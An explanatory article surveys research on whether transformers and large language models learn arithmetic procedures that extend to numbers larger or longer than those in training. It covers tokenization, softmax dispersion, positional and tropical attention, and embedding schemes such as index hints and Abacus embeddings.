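# Do large language models reason through algorithms that work on values outside their training range?

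## What is value generalization, and why is it used to tell procedures from memorized regularities?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Many such models add numbers correctly, and researchers disagree about how they do it. One view is that training leaves the model with a general procedure: a finite set of steps that gives the right answer for every valid input, whatever its size. Another is that the model has stored answers or patterns that hold only for inputs close to its training data. On familiar inputs the two look the same. Researchers therefore keep the task fixed and change the numbers to ones outside the training range, which is the set of values that appeared in the training data for that task. Value generalization is correct performance on such numbers when the input is no longer than before. ("Values"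 here are numerical and symbolic inputs and have nothing to do with ethics.)

Suppose a model has learned addition from examples with numbers up to 999, and a user asks it for 4,812 + 7,356, which is 12,168. A lookup table covering the whole training range would have a million entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 999, but none for this pair.

A model that used heuristics, which are partial rules that narrow down an answer without fixing it, could get part of the answer right. The rule that two even numbers have an even sum still works here, as does the rule that final digits of 2 and 6 give a final 8. Other heuristics concern size. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a unit in Llama 3 8B that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. No training sum in the example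 exceeded 1,998, so nothing in training would have led the model in the example to form a similar rule for sums around 12,000. Its answer might end correctly in 8 but have every other digit wrong.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the school method of addition, which lines the numbers up and adds column by column from the right, carrying a one whenever a column exceeds 9. For 4812 + 7356, 2 + 6 gives 8, 1 + 5 gives 6, 8 + 3 gives 1 with a carry, and 4 + 7 plus the carry gives 12. The method needs one more column than it did for three-digit numbers but no new facts, since every single-digit sum involved already occurs when adding three-digit numbers.

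### How a transformer produces an answer

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design these language models use. A transformer reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The network stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts these numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors of the whole input. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

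Attention lets the computation at one position draw on earlier tokens. The network gives each earlier token a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight of token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. To write the tens digit of a sum, the network has to put most of its weight on the tens digits of the two numbers being added and on whatever determines the carry. It can't locate those digits from the tokens' content alone, so transformers add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. Without it, 12 and 21 would be hard to tell apart.

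A model runs through the same number of layers in every forward pass, however hard the problem. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, gets around this limit by spreading the work over many passes. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and later passes read them. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine kinds of numerical task and found that they relied heavily on long chains of thought. A model's scores with and without written steps therefore measure different things.

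### How numbers become tokens

Developers split numbers into tokens in several ways. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) list the methods used in models up to early 2024. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) and Bie and colleagues cover later models.

| Scheme | 4,812 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 4, 8, 1, 2 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 |
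| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | 481, 2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3, probably Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Whatever strings were frequent in the training text | no fixed pattern | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, GPT-J |

Claude's scheme is only probable because Bie and colleagues inferred it from token counts, which rise by one for every three digits. Frequency-based splitting is the oldest of these schemes and the least consistent. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not.

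How a number is split into tokens changes what the model has to learn. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use the example 347 + 231 = 578. If each number is one token, the model must produce all three digits of 578 in a single forward pass, and training penalizes a wrong answer without indicating which digit was wrong. If each digit is a token, the model produces 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, and training corrects each digit separately. Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit addition with the digits in reverse order, so that each carry was available when the model needed it. The best versions reached 100% accuracy with digit tokens and about 85% with whole-number tokens. They also trained models that used one scheme for the question and the other for the answer, and concluded that the answer's scheme drives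 the difference. The training curves support this conclusion more clearly than the final accuracies do, since the best versions of both mixed designs reached almost 99%.

Researchers seldom take into account how models split numbers. In a survey of 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, Baeumel and colleagues found 11 that mentioned it and 83 that compared models that split numbers differently without saying so.

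Grouping digits from the left can also misalign the tokens of question and answer. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the addends begin with the tokens 830 and 352, which count ten-thousands, while the answer begins with 118, which counts hundred-thousands. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to force grouping from the right, accuracy on sums of this size rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the gain came from the grouping rather than the familiar look of 8,302,080. *IGC* (2025) describes the same problem in Llama 3.1, where the length of a number determines which token holds the units digit. In 481 it is the last part of the only token, and in 4812 it is alone in a second token. Some wrong answers on unfamiliar numbers may therefore come from the way numbers are split into tokens, regardless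 of what the model has learned about addition.

### Two ways to leave the training range

*Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) gives formal definitions. Let D_tr be the distribution of training inputs and D_te the distribution of test inputs. The support of a distribution D, written supp(D), is the set of inputs it can produce.

In value generalization, training and test inputs have the same length, but the test distribution D_te can produce magnitudes that the training distribution D_tr cannot (supp(D_te) \ supp(D_tr) ≠ ∅). In length generalization, the entries come from the same range as in training, but the test sequences are longer than any in training. In both cases, the model generalizes if its expected error on D_te stays comparable to its error on D_tr, though the definition sets no threshold for "comparable".

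The condition on values is weak because a single new input satisfies it. In Hashemi and colleagues' example, training numbers lie between −5 and 5 and test numbers between −10 and 10. If the test numbers are spread evenly, half of them fall inside the training range, and most test lists will mix familiar numbers with new ones. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) built a stricter test in *Positional Attention*. They trained models to sort lists, or to compute running sums, minima and medians, on numbers between −2 and 2. For the test, they widened the range to between −2c and 2c, with c above 1, and redrew any list whose sampling interval lay entirely within the training range. For lists of n numbers, the chance that a test list still falls within the training range is then at most of the order of 1/(nc²).

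Length tests usually separate training data from test data more clearly. In the standard example, given in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a model is trained on 10-digit additions and tested on 20-digit ones, so no test input could have occurred in training. *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023) accordingly treats length generalization as an extreme case of out-of-distribution testing, which uses data from a different distribution than the training data.

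In a paper on a replacement for softmax attention, Hashemi and colleagues call value generalization the "clearest evidence" that a model doing arithmetic has learned the rule rather than a lookup table. It does rule out a lookup table, which has no entries outside the range it covers. It is weaker evidence against heuristics, because some of them, such as the rule about even numbers, hold for numbers of any size. A model with enough rules of that kind could pass some value tests without having a general procedure. Whether any finite set of tests could prove that a model follows a rule is a separate problem, and no choice of test range solves it.

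### Why the two tests merge for written numbers

In the experiments of Back de Luca and colleagues, the network receives each number as a quantity. The number 40 takes up as much space as 2, so a list can contain larger values without getting longer. Language models receive numbers as digits, and three digits can express only the values from 0 to 999. For a model trained on that whole range, any larger value is also a longer string.

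*Attend or Perish* (2025) is a benchmark in which models are trained on sums of numbers with one to four digits and tested on numbers with five to ten. A pretrained Llama model fine-tuned on the task scored about 97% on the short sums and under 2% on the long ones. The test numbers were larger and also had digits in positions the model had never had to process, so the drop in score could be due to either or both.

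The number at which a second token is first needed depends on the tokenizer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 10 as one token in Llama 3 and as two in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Llama 3 first needs a second token at 1,000.

Giving every number its own token would keep the length constant, but if 4,812 never occurred in training, its vector would contain no information about the number. This problem arose in a counting task in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), which trained models on sequences of up to 50 items over 32 symbols, then tested them separately on longer sequences and on a vocabulary of 64 symbols. Standard tokens cannot work for unseen symbols, so the second test needed other ways to feed symbols into the network. Failure on an untrained token is very weak evidence about whether a model has learned a procedure, because the model has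 no way to tell what the token stands for.

A partial solution is to withhold something from training and test the model on it in numbers of familiar length. *Nothing from Something* (2026) removed one digit at a time from the arithmetic training data of a model the size of GPT-2, then tested the model on the missing digit. Digits in the middle of the range were easiest, and zero and nine were hardest. In base 8, difficulty again rose towards both ends of the range. This pattern suggests that the model infers a missing digit from its neighbours on either side, which is harder at the edge of the range and impossible beyond it. However, this tests new symbols and has little bearing on numbers as large as 4,812.

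### What each hypothesis predicts

If a model relies on memorized regularities, its accuracy should be high up to the edge of the training range and collapse just past it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make this prediction for addition in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Longer numbers don't change the rule for addition, so a model that has the rule should still succeed on numbers longer than those in its training examples, or at worst lose accuracy gradually as memory and precision run short. Barman and colleagues take a sudden drop as the sign of regularities tied to the training distribution. Early evidence of such drops comes from *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), which reported no case in which its models could handle more digits than they had trained on.

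Heuristics should fail unevenly, because some rules still work outside the training range and others do not. A model might get the last digit right and the leading digits wrong, or solve one sum and miss a similar one. Nikankin and colleagues saw this kind of unevenness even on familiar numbers. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it missed. On average, more heuristics applied to the missed problems, but together they supported the correct answer somewhat less strongly. All the numbers in this study were single tokens, so how the heuristics behave on longer numbers is still a prediction.

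If a model follows a general procedure but makes occasional errors, its accuracy should decline slowly as calculations get longer. If each step independently goes wrong with probability p, a calculation with n steps comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, that is 97% for three steps, 90% for ten and 37% for a hundred, with no abrupt change at the edge of the training range. Bie and colleagues use this formula for one kind of error, in which a model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Only about a fifth of the columns in random sums pose that risk, so n counts just those columns and grows more slowly than the number of digits.

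The slow decline depends on p staying the same when the numbers become unfamiliar. If p jumped from 1% to 30% at the edge of the training range, a ten-step calculation would succeed about 3% of the time, and the accuracy graph would look like the collapse of a memorized regularity. The wrong answers help to distinguish the two cases. A model that follows a procedure with occasional slips should get most digits right and make its errors at identifiable steps, whereas there is no reason to expect close answers from a model with nothing to apply beyond that range.

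## Why do transformers go wrong on values larger than any they were trained on?

Networks for processing language failed on unfamiliar numbers before large language models existed. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained small networks, called probes, to recover a number's value from the vectors that several older systems used for words, such as 71.0 from the vector for "71". They trained the probes on 80% of the whole numbers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000. The probes were accurate inside the training range and failed outside it. With vectors from BERT, an early transformer, the predictions usually stayed near the highest value in training, while with those from word2vec, an older method without attention, they fell as the numbers rose.

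Wallace and colleagues trained other probes to pick the largest of five numbers, using numbers from 0 to 150 for training and 151 to 200 for testing. A network that read the numbers character by character still picked correctly 82% of the time. With BERT's vectors, the probe was correct only 14% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The way a number enters a network therefore matters a great deal, but these results don't show whether the vectors or the probes caused the failure. Later experiments separate the possible causes, some of which would produce wrong answers even if a model had learned the right steps.

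### Symbols that never occurred in training

A model cannot interpret a token that never occurred in training, and it is also unlikely to write one. At each step, training raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the probability of all the others, so a token that is never correct only becomes less likely. If 12,168 were a single token that the model had never seen as an answer, the model would be very unlikely to produce it, even if its layers had computed the sum.

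Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, encountered this problem in BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which a planner rearranges a stack of numbered blocks. Their small transformer works in a loop. On each pass it reads one instruction, containing the current and desired arrangements, and writes the next move and the next instruction. They trained it on 500 random arrangements for each stack size from 5 to 40 blocks, and it then solved all 50 new arrangements at every size. It also solved all 40,320 possible starting orders of eight blocks. But planning failed when they replaced one block's number with a number absent from training. Because the model had not been trained on that token, the failure is weak evidence about whether it had learned the procedure.

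Their experiments with the Tower of Hanoi show more precisely where the fault lies. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The model keeps a numbered list of instructions and must update the numbering itself. After adding instructions 7, 8 and 9, for instance, it must record that the next free number is 10. A solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and for 15 disks the numbering runs to almost 50,000.

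Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld a random share of the individual steps from training. With 5% withheld, the model solved 92% of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks on average, and with 50% withheld it solved 41%. Most failures occurred at a disk number or instruction number that was missing from training, and the usual error was a wrong sum in the numbering. When the model instead wrote the numbering symbolically, as "next number plus one", and ordinary software did the sums, success rose to 100% at every size with much less training data. The model had learned the planning procedure but made mistakes in its arithmetic when the numbers were unfamiliar.

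Large language models rarely process a number token that was absent from their training data. Most represent numbers using either the ten digits or the 1,110 possible strings of one to three digits, and nearly all of these are common in ordinary text. Unfamiliar tokens therefore don't explain their errors on large numbers.

### Outputs with a ceiling

A network can also fail on larger values when its input contains no new symbols. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on numbers given to the network as numerical values. Each prompt lists points on a straight line (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on) and ends with a new x, and the model has to predict f(x). Two points determine a line f(x) = ax + b, so a model that had learned a general procedure such as linear regression would get the answer right for numbers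 of any size.

One set of models was trained on functions f(x) = ax + b with a, b and x all between −5 and 5, so f(x) could only range from −30 to 30 in training (5 × 5 + 5 = 30). Their predictions stayed roughly within that range. For f(x) = 9x, the largest model approximates the function well at x = 3, where the right answer is 27. The right answer passes 30 at x ≈ 3.33, and at x = 4, where it is 36, the model's prediction is still near 30.

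This behaviour does not fit a table of lines memorized in training, because no training line had a slope of 9. It does not fit regression either, because the points in the prompt determine the line's value at x = 4 as fully as at x = 3. For a much steeper function, such as f(x) = 40x + 40, the predictions became erratic but still fell between −30 and 30.

Other models were trained on numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which has no largest value, though extreme values are rare. On f(x) = 10x, a larger model had its ceiling near 13.7 and a smaller one near 12. In another test, Naim and colleagues drew the slopes and intercepts from a distribution ten times as wide as in training. The mean squared error of a 12-layer model rose from about 0 to 73.5. Always answering zero would give an error of 199. Averaging the three nearest points in the prompt gives 4.0,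 so the prompts contained enough information for a far better answer than the model's.

Training on a wider range lets a model handle larger values but makes it less precise. Models trained on numbers from −10 to 10 coped with larger values, but they were significantly worse on small numbers than models trained only on small numbers.

Naim and colleagues conjecture that the models memorize the extremes of their training data and use them as limits. The ceilings on the models' output remained when the researchers removed every layer except attention. Layer normalization, a step in which many transformers rescale the vector at each position to a standard length, may also contribute. If the predicted number is a weighted sum w · z of the entries of such a vector z, it can never exceed |w| |z|. Training can raise or lower this limit but cannot remove it.

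A language model that writes numbers as digits doesn't have this limit. It doesn't need to produce larger output values to answer 9,999 than to answer 1,111, because in both cases it only has to assign a high probability to the right tokens.

### Softmax and the number of items

Many calculations require attention to pick out one item, such as the largest number in a list. Softmax gives every item some weight, and as the list grows, the small weights of the wrong items add up.

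How much weight can the right item get? Suppose that there are n items and that no two scores differ by more than D. Let s be the highest score. The other n − 1 scores are then at least s − D, so the weight of the top item is at most

e^s / (e^s + (n − 1) e^(s − D)) = e^D / (e^D + n − 1).

With D = 5, this bound is about 0.94 for 10 items, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. For the top item to keep at least half of the weight, D must be at least ln(n − 1), which is 2.2 for 10 items and 6.9 for 1,000. Training on short lists doesn't require a network to produce score differences that large. Hashemi and colleagues add that the gap between the two highest scores often shrinks as the list grows, for example when a problem's costs all come from the same distribution. Researchers call the resulting spread of weight across items "dispersion".

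Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, demonstrated dispersion in a network whose weights were set by hand, which rules out poor training as the cause. The network's task, taken from the card game SET, was to find two cards on the table that complete a set with the card in hand. Mohsenvand tuned the temperature, the number that divides all scores before softmax, for tables of 8 cards. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores. With the temperature fixed at this value, the network made errors on tables of 48 or more cards.

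A second experiment used networks trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16 items. One network compared the items' priorities and then used a soft count of the rivals that outranked each item. It was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. Mohsenvand then kept the same weights but read the scores at a temperature of zero, where only the best score counts. Accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size tested, which shows that the network had learned the right comparisons and that the soft reading caused the errors.

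Reading at zero temperature does not fix every error, because the scores themselves may be slightly off. In other networks that Mohsenvand trained on this task, the scores were off by a few thousandths of the range of priorities. These errors made no visible difference with 16 items, but with thousands of items the priorities lie so close together that the errors determined the answer.

### Softmax and the size of the values

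Dispersion depends on the number of items, n. Larger values in a list of the same length don't change n, but they can change the scores.

In standard attention, the score between two positions is the product of two quantities, one computed from each position's vector. If numbers enter the network as quantities and all become ten times larger, both factors can grow tenfold and the score a hundredfold. The parts of the score that come from positional encodings do not grow, so position has less influence relative to content.

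Suppose a network adds two numbers by averaging them and doubling the result, which requires equal weights. Training on 1 and 2 might leave a difference of 0.02 between the two scores, which gives weights of 0.505 and 0.495. The answer is then 2.99 instead of 3, an error so small that training does little to correct it. For 10 and 20, the difference in scores becomes 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the answer is 22.4 instead of 30. The same parameters that approximate addition in the training range compute something else outside it.

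The effect can help a network that finds a maximum by giving larger numbers higher scores, because larger values spread the scores further apart and concentrate the weight on the right item. The effect also occurs only in networks that receive numbers as quantities. In a language model, the stored vector for the token 9 is only as long as needed to distinguish it from the token 1, so scores in the first layer do not grow with the number.

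### Straight lines outside the training range

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Its units often use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. The graph of a single unit is two straight pieces that meet at a bend. A network of such units has finitely many bends, and its output continues in a straight line past the last bend.

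Whether continuing in a straight line beyond the training range leads to errors depends on the task. A ReLU network can approximate x² well between −2 and 2 with a series of short straight pieces. If the last piece passes through (2, 4) with a slope of 3.5, the network outputs 4 + 3.5 × 8 = 32 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. More training examples between −2 and 2 would not help much, because x² keeps getting steeper beyond 2 while the network's slope stays fixed.

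A ReLU network can, by contrast, compute the maximum of two numbers exactly, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). For 3 and 7 this gives 3 + 4 = 7, and for 3,000 and 7,000 it gives 3,000 + 4,000 = 7,000. A network that learns this formula has a rule that works for numbers of every size. Back de Luca and colleagues use the term "algorithmic alignment", from Xu and colleagues (2020), for the idea that a network generalizes better when its structure matches that of the algorithm it has to learn. For the maximum, one ReLU unit matches the algorithm's one comparison.

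### Attention that ignores the numbers

Back de Luca and colleagues developed positional attention, in which the attention scores depend only on the positional encodings. Each position therefore draws on the same other positions in the same proportions, whatever numbers they contain.

In many parallel algorithms, the values don't affect which positions exchange information. To find the minimum of eight numbers, for example, a program can compare them in pairs, then compare the four smaller numbers in pairs, then compare the last two. A standard transformer can approximate the minimum with one attention layer, and its accuracy depends on how sharply softmax picks out one item. A positional transformer needs about log₂ n layers for n numbers but can compute the minimum exactly.

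There is also a reason to expect such a network to cope with larger values. With fixed weights, attention only takes averages, and averages grow in proportion to the numbers. The correct answers to the tasks in these experiments grow the same way. If every number in a list is multiplied by ten, so are its running sums, its minimum and the entries of the sorted list.

Both kinds of network had the same number of layers and were trained on the same numbers between −2 and 2. The table gives their median squared error, adjusted for scale, in that range and on numbers up to ten times as large. The last column is for networks that had some further training on the larger numbers.

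| Task | Attention | Training range | Tenfold range | Tenfold range, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | positional | 0.000006 | 0.0013 | 0.00001 |
| Running sum | standard | 0.000005 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Running minimum | positional | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| Running minimum | standard | 0.000002 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Sorting | positional | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Sorting | standard | 0.0009 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

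On numbers larger than any in training, the standard transformers' errors were about 350 to 830 times as large as the positional transformers' errors. Inside the training range, neither design was consistently better.

In the further training, Back de Luca and colleagues updated only the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on from each position. They froze the rest of the network, including the parts that determine how much weight each position gets. After 20 passes over data from the larger range, the positional transformers were about as accurate as they had been in the original training range. The standard transformers improved but remained far behind. This fits the view that larger numbers disturb the standard transformers' attention weights, since changing what attention passes on did not close the gap.

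Tests did not support several other explanations. Standard transformers still performed worse even with 50,000 training examples instead of 5,000. Making them smaller did not close the gap either, though it should have helped if they had been overfitting. Rotary positional encodings, which many language models use, reduced the error only somewhat. After comparing seven designs, Back de Luca and colleagues concluded that it was important to compute attention scores from fixed positional encodings alone and to keep those encodings out of the information that attention passes on.

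The positional transformers did not learn an exact procedure, though. For sorting, their error on the tenfold range was about 6 times their training error, and for running sums it was over 200 times. Under a stricter measure, a list was correct only if every entry was within both 5% and 0.05 of the right value. The positional transformers also did much better than the standard ones on this measure, but a fixed tolerance of 0.05 becomes very hard to meet as the numbers grow.

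#### A task with text and numbers

Language models have to find the relevant numbers in a text before they can calculate. Back de Luca and colleagues built a small version of this problem. Each input lists eight categories with their values, such as Cat5 with 1.23 and Cat8 with 2.23, along with two decoy labels that have no value, and ends with a request, such as finding the minimum over four of the categories. In training, the labels ran from Cat1 to Cat20 and the values from 0 to 5. In the test, the labels ran from Cat21 to Cat40, the decoys looked different, and the upper limit on the values went as high as 50.

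The positional transformer again had a lower error than the standard one. The new labels are a milder change than the unseen block number in BlocksWorld, because the network reads text character by character and every character in Cat28 occurred in training.

Back de Luca and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model from 2019, on 50,000 examples of this task. They wrote every value with two digits before the decimal point and two after it, so larger values did not take up more digits. The experiment therefore separates the effect of larger values from the effect of longer numbers unusually well for a language model test. Training values stopped at 5, so their tens digit was always 0. In the test, the tens digit went up to 5.

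The positional transformer did better than GPT-2 outside the training range, but the comparison was uneven. The positional transformer received the values as quantities, whereas GPT-2 read and wrote them as text. GPT-2 was also trained for only 3 passes over its data, compared with 2,000 for the positional transformer. The researchers left out cases where GPT-2 did not produce a number. They warn that the result does not suggest positional transformers would outperform large language models at general reasoning about text.

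#### Where fixed attention fails

Positional attention did poorly on a task called k-hop induction heads. In the basic version, the network has to continue a pattern. If b followed a earlier in the sequence and a has just appeared again, the answer is b. With several hops, the network repeats this lookup, and each result determines where the next lookup starts. The relevant positions change with every input, so fixed attention is a poor fit. On sequences of 30 letters with up to three hops, standard transformers reached an error close to zero with as few as three layers, while positional transformers needed many more layers to come near that.

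This was on the letters a to e, which were in the training data. When the test used f to j, the positional transformers failed. Almost any network of this kind should fail on those letters, because they had no trained vectors and had never been correct answers in training. Back de Luca and colleagues suggest that the task's changing pattern of communication makes it hard for training to find good parameters, but the results on a to e are better evidence of the limits of fixed attention.

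### Attention without softmax

Hashemi and colleagues left the numbers in the scores and replaced softmax. Their design, tropical attention, uses arithmetic in which the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication, so the "sum" of 2 and 5 is 5 and their "product" is 7. Many algorithms for finding the best solution to a problem use only these two operations. For example, a program can find the longest route between two towns by adding up the lengths of the roads on each route and taking the maximum.

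Tropical attention measures the distance between two vectors x and y as max(x_i − y_i) − min(x_i − y_i). For x = (3, 7, 1) and y = (1, 2, 0), the differences are 2, 5 and 1, so the distance is 4. Adding 1,000 to every entry of x leaves the distance at 4. The design also uses logarithms, which turn multiplication by ten into the addition of a constant, so a change of scale that affects all entries equally can cancel out.

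Hashemi and colleagues report that tropical attention generalizes better than any earlier method, both to longer inputs and to larger values, on eleven tasks, including shortest paths, several knapsack problems and making change with the fewest coins. In one example, they trained networks to select an item by rank from lists of 8 numbers, then examined the attention weights on lists of up to 1,024. Tropical attention still concentrated on a few items, while the weights of two softmax versions spread out as the lists grew. These tasks suit tropical attention particularly well because their standard solutions use the same operations.

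Lowering the temperature of ordinary softmax is a simpler way to sharpen attention, but it interferes with training. As the temperature T approaches zero, the sensitivity of the attention weights to small changes in the scores grows like 1/T, and the gradients used to adjust the network can become very large or vanish. Mohsenvand's cold attention uses exact yes-or-no tests to compute answers and a smooth approximation only to adjust the network during training.

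Cold attention counts how many items meet a condition, and passes on only whether one count is larger than another or equal to it. A network with cold attention, trained to find the highest priority in sets of at most 16 items, was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384.

For larger values, the more relevant results come from CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms with training inputs of up to 16 items and test inputs of 64. On 12 of the thirty tasks, the input's numbers affect the answer only through comparisons between them. Mohsenvand's network for these tasks provably gives the same answer when the numbers are replaced with any others in the same order, so it treats the lists 3, 1, 2 and 3,000, 10, 200 identically. It was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 tasks.

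The same property makes this version unsuitable for addition, where the answer depends on the amounts and not just on their order. For the other 18 tasks, Mohsenvand used a more general design that takes in the numbers themselves and lacks that guarantee. Both versions also need a lot of computation. They store information on every pair of items, and the computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the input makes each round take about eight times as much.

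### Why the design matters when the data stay the same

Training data between −2 and 2 does not determine what a network should output at 20. The function f(x) = x and a function that equals x up to 2 and then stays at 2 both fit every training example perfectly, so which one a network learns depends on its design and training method. The models with ceilings learned something like the second function, while the positional transformers came much closer to the first.

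A failure on larger values therefore does not show that transformers cannot carry out the procedure. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that for inputs of a given length, a positional transformer with enough layers can approximate any computation in a standard model of parallel computing, and that it can also simulate a standard transformer. Earlier work had shown that standard transformers can simulate the same model of computing. By this measure both designs can do the tasks in the table, though they need networks of different sizes. The gap in accuracy comes from the solutions that training finds. In Mohsenvand's experiment on priorities, training had found the right comparisons, and the errors came only from how the network combined them.

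Success on larger values requires the same careful interpretation, because the designers may have built in part of the rule. In positional attention, the numbers cannot affect which positions exchange information. The network does not have to learn this restriction, which suits running sums but not k-hop induction heads. On tasks that depend only on order, cold attention cannot respond to the size of the numbers, so a test that enlarges them but keeps their order cannot show what the network learned.

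Large language models have neither of these restrictions. Their attention can depend on any feature of the text, and they have to learn from examples which digits belong together and that the same steps apply to every column. If such a model succeeds on values outside its training range, its design explains less of the success, so the result is stronger evidence that the model learned the rule in training.

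## Can a model trained on short numbers learn to calculate with longer ones?

Few people outside the companies that build large language models know which arithmetic problems their training data included. The clearest evidence on longer numbers therefore comes from experiments in which researchers chose the training problems. The first results were poor. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on additions of up to 15 digits. Even a version with 3 billion parameters got none of the 20-digit additions right. Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*, trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on text versions of the thirty algorithms in CLRS-30. Although the model wrote out intermediate states before most answers, it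 "barely" extrapolated to larger inputs. By contrast, networks that receive the same problems as graphs can handle inputs four times the training size.

After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the largest version of T5 got 98.8% of 60-digit additions right. Nogueira and colleagues had the model label the place of every digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". These labels hint at what goes wrong on longer numbers. When a smaller version trained on up to 30 digits had to add 60-digit numbers, its labels ran correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, jumped to 10e27 and then ran correctly to the end. Whatever it had learned about adding digits, the model had lost track of where it was in the number and skipped ten places.

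### Which digits belong together

The school method lines numbers up from the right, so in 653 + 49 = 702 it adds 3 to 9 and 5 to 4. A model that got every single-digit sum and carry right but lined the numbers up from the left would add 6 to 4 and 5 to 9, in effect computing 653 + 490 = 1,143.

When an addition problem is written as text, other tokens separate the digits that must be added together. If each digit is one token and so is the plus sign, the 9 in "653+49" comes three tokens after the 3, and the 4 comes three tokens after the 5. The gap is always one more than the number of digits in the second number. A model trained on numbers of up to 10 digits has therefore never had to pair digits more than 11 tokens apart, but adding two 20-digit numbers requires pairing digits 21 tokens apart.

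Unfamiliar distances between tokens cause errors even when the input is no longer than before. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, within a fixed window of 256 tokens. The models copied accurately at these delays but less accurately at others. At new delays, models with rotary positional encoding performed worst and those without positional encoding performed best. Models without positional encoding can still infer some order because each position receives information only from earlier ones. Copying involves no arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add could still fail on long numbers solely because the distances between digits are unfamiliar.

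### Marking the columns

The simplest remedy is to have the model write the answer backwards, starting with the units. In the usual order, it has to work out every carry before it writes anything, because the first digit can depend on a carry that starts in the units, as in 499 + 501 = 1000. In reverse order, each digit after the units depends only on the digits in its own column and the carry from the previous column.

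Writing the digits in reverse makes each step easier but doesn't help a model line up the columns, and it made T5 less accurate on numbers longer than those in training. After training on up to 50 digits, the 220-million-parameter version got 86% of 60-digit additions right in the usual order and none in reverse. Nogueira and colleagues suspected that a model writing in reverse tends to stop at a length it saw in training, but some of their other outputs skipped digit places, which did not fit that explanation.

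*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* used index hints, which are letters placed before the digits to mark the columns. The sum 653 + 49 = 702 becomes "a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2", and to find the partner of the 3 after the letter d, the model only has to look for another d, however far away it is. In training, the lettering starts at a random point so that the model practices with every letter. However, the hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write them in its answer too. Accuracy also depends heavily on the random seed. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that otherwise identical models with index hints ranged from near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit additions to 0% on 90-digit ones.

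McLeish and colleagues replaced the letters with what they call Abacus embeddings. They write all numbers backwards and add a second learned vector to each digit's vector to mark the digit's place in its number. The units digits of both addends and the answer share one such vector, the tens digits share the next, and so on. Training on 20-digit numbers would normally leave the vector for the 80th place untrained, so during training the numbering of places starts at a random number from 1 to 100. If it starts at 61, the digits of a 20-digit number use vectors 61 to 80. In the test, it starts at 1.

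After a day of training on a single graphics processor with numbers of up to 20 digits, the models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The method worked only up to about 120 digits because training never used a position vector beyond the 120th. The position count started no later than 100, and the longest training answers had 21 digits.

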